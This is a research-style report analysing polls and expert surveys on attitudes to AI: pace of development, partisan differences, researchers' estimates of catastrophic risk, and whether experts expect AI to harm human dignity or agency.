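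Young adults seem to stand out less in how much AI worries them than in their pessimism about how it will turn out. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, about eight in ten millennials, members of Generation X and baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with at most 79% of Generation Z.

### Other countries

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average across 30 countries, 52% of people are excited about products and services that use AI and 53% say AI makes them nervous, so at least 5% must be both. People in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the most excited and among the most likely to expect AI to help the economy.

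Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at the university, likewise ranks Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. That figure alone doesn't show that they welcome the change. Most American voters also told Change Research they expected their lives to change, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better.

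Opinion has also moved in different directions. Between 2022 and 2025, people in many of the 30 countries became more likely to say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 12 percentage points.

The closest thing to an international policy question comes from a 21-country survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google. Respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google has an interest in that result, and the choice leaves out safety, the usual reason Americans give for wanting to slow AI down. Someone could oppose protecting those industries and still want AI companies to pass safety tests first.

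What people expect AI to do for their own economy explains these differences better than national income does, as Ipsos suggests. National income is a common explanation because people in poorer countries have more to gain from growth and less to lose from disruption. But Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, doesn't fit, and within the United States richer people are more hopeful. Economic expectations also match individuals' views. In YouGov's May poll, 55% of those who thought AI would benefit everyone economically were optimistic about its long-term effects, while 69% of those who doubted it were pessimistic. But this explanation is nearly circular, since somebody who likes AI for other reasons will probably expect it to help the economy too.

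Trust in government may also affect what people expect from AI. Across the Ipsos countries, an average of 54% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, whereas only 25% of Americans told Pew they had at least some confidence in theirs to do it effectively. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. If such trust strongly shaped what people expect from AI, the parties should now be far apart on whether it will be bad for society, but they differ by six points. Without a 2024 figure for comparison, this is only weak evidence against this explanation.

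The samples may exaggerate the differences between countries. In poorer countries, people who answer online surveys are more likely than others there to be educated, well off and living in cities. In Pew's US data, people who expect AI to be bad for them outnumber those who expect it to be good by eight points, but among upper-income Americans the hopeful lead by ten. A survey that reached only upper-income Americans would therefore make the United States look 18 points more hopeful. A similar skew could explain why a poorer country appears moderately more hopeful than the United States, but a very large gap would need another explanation.

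### Why AI has not split the parties, and whether it is starting to

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment on why politicians have paid so little attention to AI. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people online, with 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They preregistered the study, filing their plan in advance so that they couldn't quietly change it to suit the results.

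Among people who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote AI, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether people would sign a petition with one of the same three messages.

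The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the statements didn't make people more willing to act. Without a statement, 45% were willing to sign any petition. That share fell by about three points after the optimistic or balanced statement and didn't clearly change after the pessimistic one. The statements also tended to move people away from the view they already held. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little reason to campaign on AI, because talking about it moves voters towards the middle. They add that parties can't yet tell which voters will gain or lose from AI.

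The result for the pessimistic message counts against this conclusion, because it suggests that a party campaigning against AI would increase demand for its policies without discouraging anyone from signing. The effects were also small, and the researchers could no longer detect any on policy views when they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. Voters often adopt positions from leaders they already support, but the politician in the study was invented and so couldn't have that effect.

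The 2026 polls show how far the parties have moved apart since.

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the United States (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% |
| | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 57% | 39% |
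| | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | August 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% |

Democrats and Republicans still expect similar things from AI. They differ more on what the government should do, but majorities of both want more regulation. Their views on data centres have not polarised, since both parties moved in the same direction within four months. People's confidence in the government mostly depends on whether their party holds the White House. Confidence in companies is a clearer warning sign of polarisation, because Pew found no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more likely to lack confidence. Democrats also worry more about work. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans feared losing their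 jobs, or some of their hours, to AI.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg centre, calls the lack of polarisation "particularly striking" in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, but the same article shows that it could quickly disappear. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap is smaller than the 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy, but far larger than any gap in the table. The answers partly reflect opinions of the two politicians, so they can't show what people would think of a policy either of them proposed. They do suggest that the experiment left out what is most likely to divide people, which is a link to particular politicians.

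The party gap on the pace of AI development was nine points and then five in YouGov's two May polls, and 22 in AP-NORC's September poll. Some of that increase is probably because AP-NORC's wording mentioned the United States. If the next few polls with the same wording also find a gap of about 20 points, the experiment's description of AI as an issue that doesn't divide voters will be out of date.

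### Who wants faster development

No large group of Americans has a majority who think AI is moving too slowly. Only 2% of adults told Pew this, so any group where most people hold that view must be smaller than 4% of adults, or its members alone would exceed the 2%. This rules out both sexes, both parties, every age group in the survey and the 24% of adults who use chatbots daily. Even with AP-NORC's figure of 8%, the group would have to be smaller than 16% of adults.

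Few people think the government regulates AI too much. In Annenberg's breakdowns by party, age and use of AI, the highest share was 14%, among people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little and 53% about the right amount.

People who work in AI would be the group most likely to want faster development, but in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey they were at least as likely to support heavy regulation as unrestricted development, and neither answer shows that they want AI to move faster. Outside the United States, the most likely places to find that view would be Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, where people are excited about AI and expect it to help their economies. But the Ipsos results don't show whether they want it to move faster.

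## Do AI researchers want faster or slower progress?

When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in October 2023 which speed of AI progress would be best for humanity, they split almost evenly: 38% chose faster, 35% chose slower and 27% chose the current speed. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70% thought society should prioritise more.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

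AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal) and offered them $50 to take its survey. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The survey asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, give the exact shares:

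| Rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

These shares leave out 29 people who answered "other". "Somewhat slower" was the most popular answer, but nearly two-thirds of researchers didn't want slower progress. The gap between the 38% who wanted faster progress and the 35% who wanted slower is too small to mean much. AI Impacts put most of its questions to only part of the sample, and if about half of the respondents got this one, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points. The difference at the extremes is clearer, since three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower.

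Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that rivals would get ahead. Support for a slowdown by one country or company would probably have been lower than 35%. The question also didn't cover policy, so a researcher could feel most optimistic about slower progress and still oppose a law to bring it about.

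"Current speed" meant the speed in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Progress already seemed to be accelerating. 60% of respondents said the area of AI they had worked in longest had progressed faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said the first half. If AI has sped up further since, someone who chose "current speed" in 2023 might choose "slower" today without having changed their mind.

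The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research was 70%, up from 49% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 68% in 2022. The survey defined this as research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems, not to improve what they can do. Since only 35% wanted slower progress, at least 35% of researchers must have wanted more safety research without slower progress. Similarly, most American voters in 2026 chose guardrails over a temporary ban. But the safety question was easy to agree with because it didn't say what society would have to give up in return.

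Respondents were more reserved about a more specific question, which summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system would give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but Grace and colleagues report that respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

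### What researchers thought could go wrong

Everyone in the survey was asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% between five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, but 38% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

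A researcher can belong to both the 68% who are optimists, meaning they think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, and the 38% who see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction. For example, someone in both groups might give 60% to the two good outcomes, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one. Of the optimists, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, which is about a third of all respondents.

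AI Impacts also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question:

| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
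| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second version describes only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than the first. Yet its mean estimate was 3.2 points higher, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.3. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular danger to mind. Because respondents got their version at random, the gap is good evidence that wording affects researchers too, and that their probabilities are rough.

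Combining extinction with disempowerment makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose control would answer 10%. Many headlines still reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace (2025), who leads the survey, defends its methods in *FAQ*. She says AI Impacts wanted to cover every outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. She accepts that the answers don't show how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the share was low.

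The combined question can still help test the claim about human dignity, because permanent disempowerment would be an extreme loss of human agency. A person's probability for disempowerment alone can't be higher than their probability for either extinction or disempowerment. With medians of 5% and 10%, at least half of the researchers thought permanent disempowerment was very unlikely. They may have expected milder losses of agency, which the question didn't cover.

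The survey also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 possible problems deserves over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, and 86% said it deserves substantial or extreme concern. The three problems that the fewest respondents rated as extremely concerning are among the closest to agency and dignity: people losing economic power, humans having a smaller role in decisions, and people struggling to find meaning once machines do nearly all the work. Even so, 47% said the loss of economic power deserves substantial or extreme concern. These ratings don't show how likely respondents thought each problem was.

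### Disputes over the questions, the sample and the money

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticism of the survey soon after the first results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that people will build machines better than humans at every task. The question about five outcomes did require this, but the three versions of the extinction question didn't. Their medians were at least as high, so the assumption can't explain the 5%.

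Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. This vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the answers, since the version of the question that named a cause got the highest ones. Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

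Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, describing their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting. The survey's combined forecasts give machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but don't give them the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do, but it can still be good evidence of what researchers think and want.

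How well the AI Impacts survey represents AI researchers depends on whether the 15% who responded resemble the 85% who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer. She was at least partly right. When AI Impacts compared samples of people who had and hadn't responded, it found that those with 1,000 or more citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was, which limits how much the shortage of senior researchers could have skewed the results. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

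Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this size, and that a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce a misleading result. If 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the views of the rest are unknown, the share among all the researchers AI Impacts reached could be from 6% to 91%.

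The actual error is probably much smaller. If researchers with that level of worry were one and a half times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be 29% instead of 38%. Grace also has evidence against a large bias. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started it finished. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5% to the extinction question, the same as everyone else, so that median can't be due to people with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

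This last check covers risk but not pace, and people who want fast progress may have had their own reason to skip the survey. When AI Impacts ran it again in 2024, 12 people explained why they had declined. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this motive is.

Critics also questioned the survey's funding. Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that money for this work was easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents. Funders can still influence which questions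 a survey asks, and a different funder might have wanted fewer questions about extinction. But funders who worry about AI would presumably have welcomed a majority in favor of slower progress, which the survey didn't find.

### Researchers and the public

Researchers seem less inclined than the public to want AI slowed. In the AIMS survey of mid-2023, 60% of American adults with an opinion on the pace of AI said it was too fast. A few months later, 35% of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts preferred slower progress. The two surveys used different questions and covered different countries. Among those who answered AI Impacts' main question about timing and said where they earned their first degree, 39% had studied in Asia and 26% in North America. People in several Asian countries are more hopeful about AI than Americans are, so part of the gap may come from nationality rather than expertise.

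Pew Research Center's paired surveys avoid that problem because both groups live in the United States. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its random-sample panel, and in the same year it surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. According to Loakman and Lin's summary in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the experts were significantly more optimistic than the public, particularly about medical care, the economy and education. Experts' education and income might account for some of this gap, since better-off Americans are more hopeful about AI in general.

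Loakman and Lin also ran their own survey in 2025, mostly of Europeans. Of 212 members of the public, 83% thought AI's current impact on society was negative, compared with 46% of 76 practitioners from universities and industry. Among the public, 77% expected AI's future impact to be negative, as did 51% of practitioners.

The 51% isn't good evidence that most practitioners are pessimists. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of 11 points, and these 76 were volunteers. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university mailing lists, industry contacts and social media, and looked for more members of the public on Reddit and a website where people answer each other's surveys. They criticise Pew for relying on a survey panel, but Pew chose its panel members at random. Loakman and Lin's recruitment methods are one likely reason their figure for the public, 77%,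 is far above the 40% of American adults who told Pew in February 2026 that AI would be bad for society.

The best comparison of AI researchers' and the public's views on restrictions covers only AI that could perceive and feel, for instance by experiencing pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, who were asked the same questions.

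| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% agree | 85% agree |
| Governments should regulate now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
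| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |

Researchers and the public roughly agree on how likely such systems are to exist. Researchers gave a median chance of 25% that one would exist by 2034, and the public gave 30%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%. The two groups differ mainly over what to do about such systems, and for many researchers the question is when to regulate. Since 78% of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate and 40% opposed regulating now, at least 18% would accept regulation later but not yet.

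Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements of any kind, may have widened the gap. If the public simply wanted more regulation than researchers do, it should also have been more likely to reject the statement that governments should never regulate, but it was less likely to. Acquiescence bias would explain this, though it could also mean that more of the public were unsure. The bias can't easily explain the whole 24-point gap on never building such systems, because the difference on never regulating is only eight points.

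The researchers came from the same list of authors that AI Impacts had compiled, and only 6.2% of those invited took part. The public sample came from Prolific. The results also can't be applied directly to AI in general, because some people may want to restrict AI that can feel in order to protect it, not because they want progress to slow.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI stem largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet between 41% and 51% of researchers in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

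### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts defined an expert as anyone who had recently published at one of its six venues. These people know how AI works, but only 10% had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Other surveys defined experts differently and got very different results. Grace and colleagues give the first four results in the table below, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the last.

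| Group | Number | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at two machine-learning conferences, 2019 | 524 | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 2% |
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 | 2,704 | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 5% |
| Authors at computational linguistics conferences, 2022 | 327 | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agree |
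| Computer science professors, 2023 | 216 | How optimistic are they about where AI will end up? | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | – | Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median answer "40–60%" |

The Harvard audience weren't selected as experts, but their answers show how much results depend on who chooses to take part. They answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents, but their median was about ten times the AI Impacts median of 5%. The Harvard organisers had added a word to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked it more than two years later. But the most obvious difference is that people who go to an event about whether AI could end humanity are unusually likely to think it could.

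Many researchers who specialise in AI risk chose the field because they were worried, so a survey of them can't show what the whole profession thinks. Their views still shouldn't be dismissed, because they may know more about the dangers than other researchers do. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of disaster than other respondents. Thinking about the subject may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

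*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked for a company developing the most advanced AI. The 46.7% listed beside "loss of human agency and autonomy" is the share of participants who named the subject as one of their areas of expertise, not a forecast.

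Company researchers may have different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI improving itself would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers work closer to the most advanced systems, but their careers, and often their money, are tied to the idea that those systems will be powerful.

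The interviews covered only 25 people, too few to measure the size of this difference. But industry authors were under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, so its results may understate how seriously researchers take rapid self-improvement. Its estimate of the chance of disaster is less likely to be skewed, because Grace reports that authors in industry and in universities both gave a median of at least 5%.

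News stories often quote individual researchers, who may be unusually willing to speak out. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Nanda's 10% is above the median for conference authors, but more than a third of them gave at least that probability to an outcome as bad as extinction.

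### Have researchers changed their minds since 2023?

The AI Impacts figures are three years old. In October 2025 Grace wrote that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). If the two surveys were comparable, support for slower development would have risen by at least 15 points since 2023.

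Some of that rise may be real, but the word "frontier" could explain part of it. A researcher who uses AI to read medical scans might want the largest companies to slow down while hoping for faster progress in her own field. AI Impacts asked about global AI progress as a whole, so a preference for slower progress would have included her own work. The result also depends on which researchers answered, since a survey with many safety specialists would probably find more support for slowing down than one of conference authors. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between surveys, so its 2024 results should at least show whether opinion had started to shift by then.

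## Do most experts expect AI to harm human dignity?

No survey has found that most experts expect AI to harm human dignity, and none seems to have included the question. The claim is inferred from experts' answers about related matters, such as human rights, people's control over decisions and what it means to be human, and those answers are mixed. In a late 2023 canvassing of experts, 54% expected AI to do more harm than good to basic human rights by 2040. In another about a year later, 23% expected AI to change "the essence of being human" mostly for the worse.

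Both results come from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, which ran its earlier canvassings with Pew Research Center. People sometimes make the claim about "forecasters" instead of experts, but surveys of people with forecasting records have covered subjects other than dignity. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a 2026 question about an AI-driven event that kills many people.

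### Three meanings of dignity

"Dignity" can mean a worth that every person has and nobody can lose. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) uses the word this way when it calls all people "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Prisoners and newborn babies both have this kind of dignity. On this view AI can't reduce anyone's dignity, although people can use AI to violate it by treating somebody as if they had no worth. Because this worth never changes, a survey can't track it, and can at most record how many people believe in it or how many feel worthless.

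Dignity can also mean respectful treatment, which people can get more or less of. A company treats a job applicant disrespectfully if it lets software reject her and won't tell her why. A pollster could ask people how often they experience such treatment, repeat the question every year, and ask experts to predict the results.

A third meaning is control over one's own life. This is close to human agency, the ability to make and carry out one's own decisions. Pollsters can ask people how much control they feel they have, and the Elon centre has asked experts how AI will change people's agency. Existing surveys therefore come closer to measuring this meaning than the other two.

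Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, works for a firm that lets its AI system decide whose hours to cut. She learns from an automatic message that hers have been cut, and nobody at the firm can explain why. Her employer has treated her disrespectfully and she has lost some control over her working life, though her worth as a person hasn't changed. If her manager had cut the same hours after a frank conversation, she would have lost the same control without the disrespect. The system also still saves her most of every Friday, which gives her more control over her time. If a pollster asked Ruth whether AI harms human dignity, her answer would depend on which of these she was thinking about.

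### Where the word appears

One survey question mentions dignity, but the respondents were members of the public, not experts. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 65% of American adults agree that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful.

The question was conditional, so somebody who expects AI to make work more interesting, and doesn't expect it to harm dignity, could still agree that dull work would be bad for people. In the same survey, 62% expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling, which is roughly the condition in the question. The share of adults who gave both answers, and so expect people to lose their purpose and dignity this way, could be anywhere from 27% (65 + 62 − 100) to 62%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

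The question also combines purpose with dignity, so it can't show how many people would have agreed about dignity alone. It also asks people to agree with a statement, which can inflate agreement because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. A more balanced question in the same survey produced a much less pessimistic result. When the centre asked whether AI will make it easier or harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives five years from now, 34% of adults said harder and 26% said easier.

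The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also mentions dignity. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Dignity appears only in the short introduction, which lists loss of dignity among the concerns that the race to superintelligence has raised, along with losses of freedom and control, economic obsolescence, national security risks and human extinction.

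People can sign the statement without expecting any of these losses to happen. A scientist who puts the chance of any of them at 5% could think that is far too high and sign, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Others may have signed because they worry about extinction or national security, and given no thought to dignity. The signatures also don't show what share of experts agree with the statement, since nobody counted those who read it and decided not to sign. And the statement is about superintelligence, so a signatory may still expect more ordinary AI to do people a lot of good.

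Some experts have used the word "dignity" in essays. In the centre's 2026 canvassing, the pastoral counsellor Angela Butts Chester wrote that resilience will come from anchoring change in values that honour human dignity, which is advice rather than a prediction.

The same canvassing included questions closer to dignity, but the centre didn't publish the answers. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, it asked what share of digitally connected people will cope well with AI in eight areas of life. One area was sense of self, including self-worth and purpose, and another was autonomy. The centre says it left the results out because the experts' essays didn't address these areas. Those results would be the nearest thing to an expert forecast of whether people will still feel that they matter.

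### Five canvassings of experts

The centre and its predecessor have run five canvassings related to the claim since 2018. The table gives the most relevant question from each, except for 2025, where it gives two.

| Published | Invited | Replied | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | – | 979 | Will AI leave most people better off by 2030? | 63% hopeful, 37% not |
| February 2023 | – | 540 | Will AI systems let people easily control most tech-aided decisions about their lives by 2035? | 56% no, 44% yes |
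| February 2024 | 2,000 | 328 | AI's effect on basic human rights by 2040 | 54% more negative, 23% even, 21% more positive |
| April 2025 | Over 2,000 | 301 | AI's effect on people's agency by 2035 | 44% more negative, 16% even, 29% more positive |
| April 2025 | Over 2,000 | 301 | AI's overall effect on being human by 2035 | 23% mostly worse, 50% equal, 16% mostly better |
| April 2026 | Over 4,000 | 386 | How satisfied will most people be with AI's influence over their lives? | 32% more dissatisfied, 33% equal, 31% more satisfied |

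In 2018 the experts had only two answers to choose from. Fortune (2018) reports that one described a future in which AI enhances human capacities and empowers people, and the other a future in which it lessens their autonomy and agency and leaves them worse off. Neither answer fit an expert who expected people to become richer and healthier but less autonomous. Many of the 63% may have had such mixed expectations, because most of the experts, hopeful or not, expressed concern about AI's long-term effects on "the essential elements of being human". It would therefore be accurate to report either that most experts were hopeful or that most were concerned.

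The question's introduction may have encouraged such concerns, since the experts read there that analysts expect people to become even more dependent on networked AI (Elon University, *Survey X*, 2018).

It is tempting to compare the 63% who were hopeful in 2018 with the 16% who expected change mostly for the better in 2025. But the 2025 question offered a middle answer, and half of the experts chose it. Altogether, 61% chose the middle answer, expected little change or didn't know. If they had been forced to take a side, 77% of them would have had to choose the hopeful one to bring the total back to 63%:

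$$\frac{63 - 16}{61} \approx 77\%$$

There could have been that many, but it is unlikely, so experts probably became gloomier between 2018 and 2025. It is impossible to say how much gloomier, because the questions and the experts who replied were different.

The 2023 canvassing is the best evidence that most experts expect people to lack control over decisions made with AI. Of the 540 experts who replied, 56% told Pew Research Center and Elon University that developers won't design AI systems so that people can easily control most of the decisions technology helps to make about their lives. The other 44% said they "hope or expect" that developers will. Some of the 44% may have hoped for this but expected the same outcome as the majority.

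The majority didn't necessarily expect people to lose control they have now, though, because the question was only whether AI would be easy to control by 2035. Banks already use software to help decide who gets a loan, and few borrowers can easily control it. An expert who thought this would continue should have answered "no", as should one who thought people would be able to keep control but only with effort.

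The result on human rights is the strongest support for the dignity claim, because the question was about net harm and a majority of the experts expected it. Rainie and Anderson (2024) report in *A New Age of Enlightenment?* that 32% expected AI's effect on basic human rights to be somewhat more negative than positive, and 22% far more negative. Many people think of human rights as protecting dignity, so someone who expects AI to damage rights will often expect it to lead to undignified treatment too.

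But the experts may have been thinking mainly of privacy. On the next item in the published list, 79% expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy. Privacy is a human right, so an expert who foresaw much more surveillance and no other change could reasonably have given a negative answer on rights. Someone who believes dignity is a worth that nobody can lose would also say that AI can damage rights without reducing anyone's dignity.

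The majority is also narrow. About 250 experts answered the question, so 54% is about 135 people. If ten of them had answered differently, there would have been no majority.

In 2026 the centre found that 56% of the experts expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions, usually within ten years. This doesn't show how many expected people to lose agency, because the question grouped tools that influence decisions, such as a driver's route planner, with systems that make them, such as one that decides who gets a job. Only 32% expected most people to be more dissatisfied than satisfied with AI's role. If about the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of the experts expected AI to play a part in most decisions but didn't expect most people to be dissatisfied on balance.

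That doesn't settle whether those people would keep their dignity. People can be content with very little control over their lives, and someone who thinks of dignity as control might find that contentment the most worrying part.

### Who these experts are

The experts in these canvassings are people who know about technology and society, and only a minority of them build AI. In the canvassing the centre published in 2024, 33% of those who named their main area of interest were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists, 14% were futurists or consultants, and 9% were technology developers or administrators. Of those who gave their location, 62% were in North America.

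People with this background may be better than AI researchers at judging how a technology will affect institutions and relationships. But the centre chose them for their knowledge, not for a record of accurate predictions. At least half of the AI researchers who answered a question about permanent disempowerment, a far more extreme loss of agency, thought it very unlikely.

It is also hard to know how the experts who replied differ from those who didn't. At most 15% of those invited replied in 2025, and under 10% in 2026. The centre also asks for an essay, which may put off busy people with mild opinions more than people who think something important is at stake.

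### How nine traits become "most experts"

In the 2025 canvassing, the centre asked how AI is likely to affect 12 human capacities and behaviours by 2035, compared with a time when people weren't using advanced AI. As the Imagining the Digital Future Center summarises the results, the experts predicted mostly negative change in nine of them:

- social and emotional intelligence
- the capacity and willingness to think deeply
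- trust in shared values and norms
- confidence in one's own abilities
- empathy and moral judgement
- mental well-being
- sense of agency
- sense of identity and purpose
- metacognition, or thinking analytically about one's own thinking.

They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

Nine out of 12 is a count of traits, not of experts, so it doesn't show that most experts expect AI to harm what makes us human. Readers could easily conclude that it does, because nine is most of the traits and they will naturally take "the experts predicted" to mean that most of the experts did.

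Suppose ten experts are asked about agency. Four expect mostly negative change, three expect mostly positive change, two expect an even mix and one expects little change. More expect net harm than net benefit, so agency goes on the negative list, even though six of the ten didn't predict net harm. If the same happens with eight other traits, a summary can truthfully list nine traits under "mostly negative" without a majority having predicted net harm to any of them.

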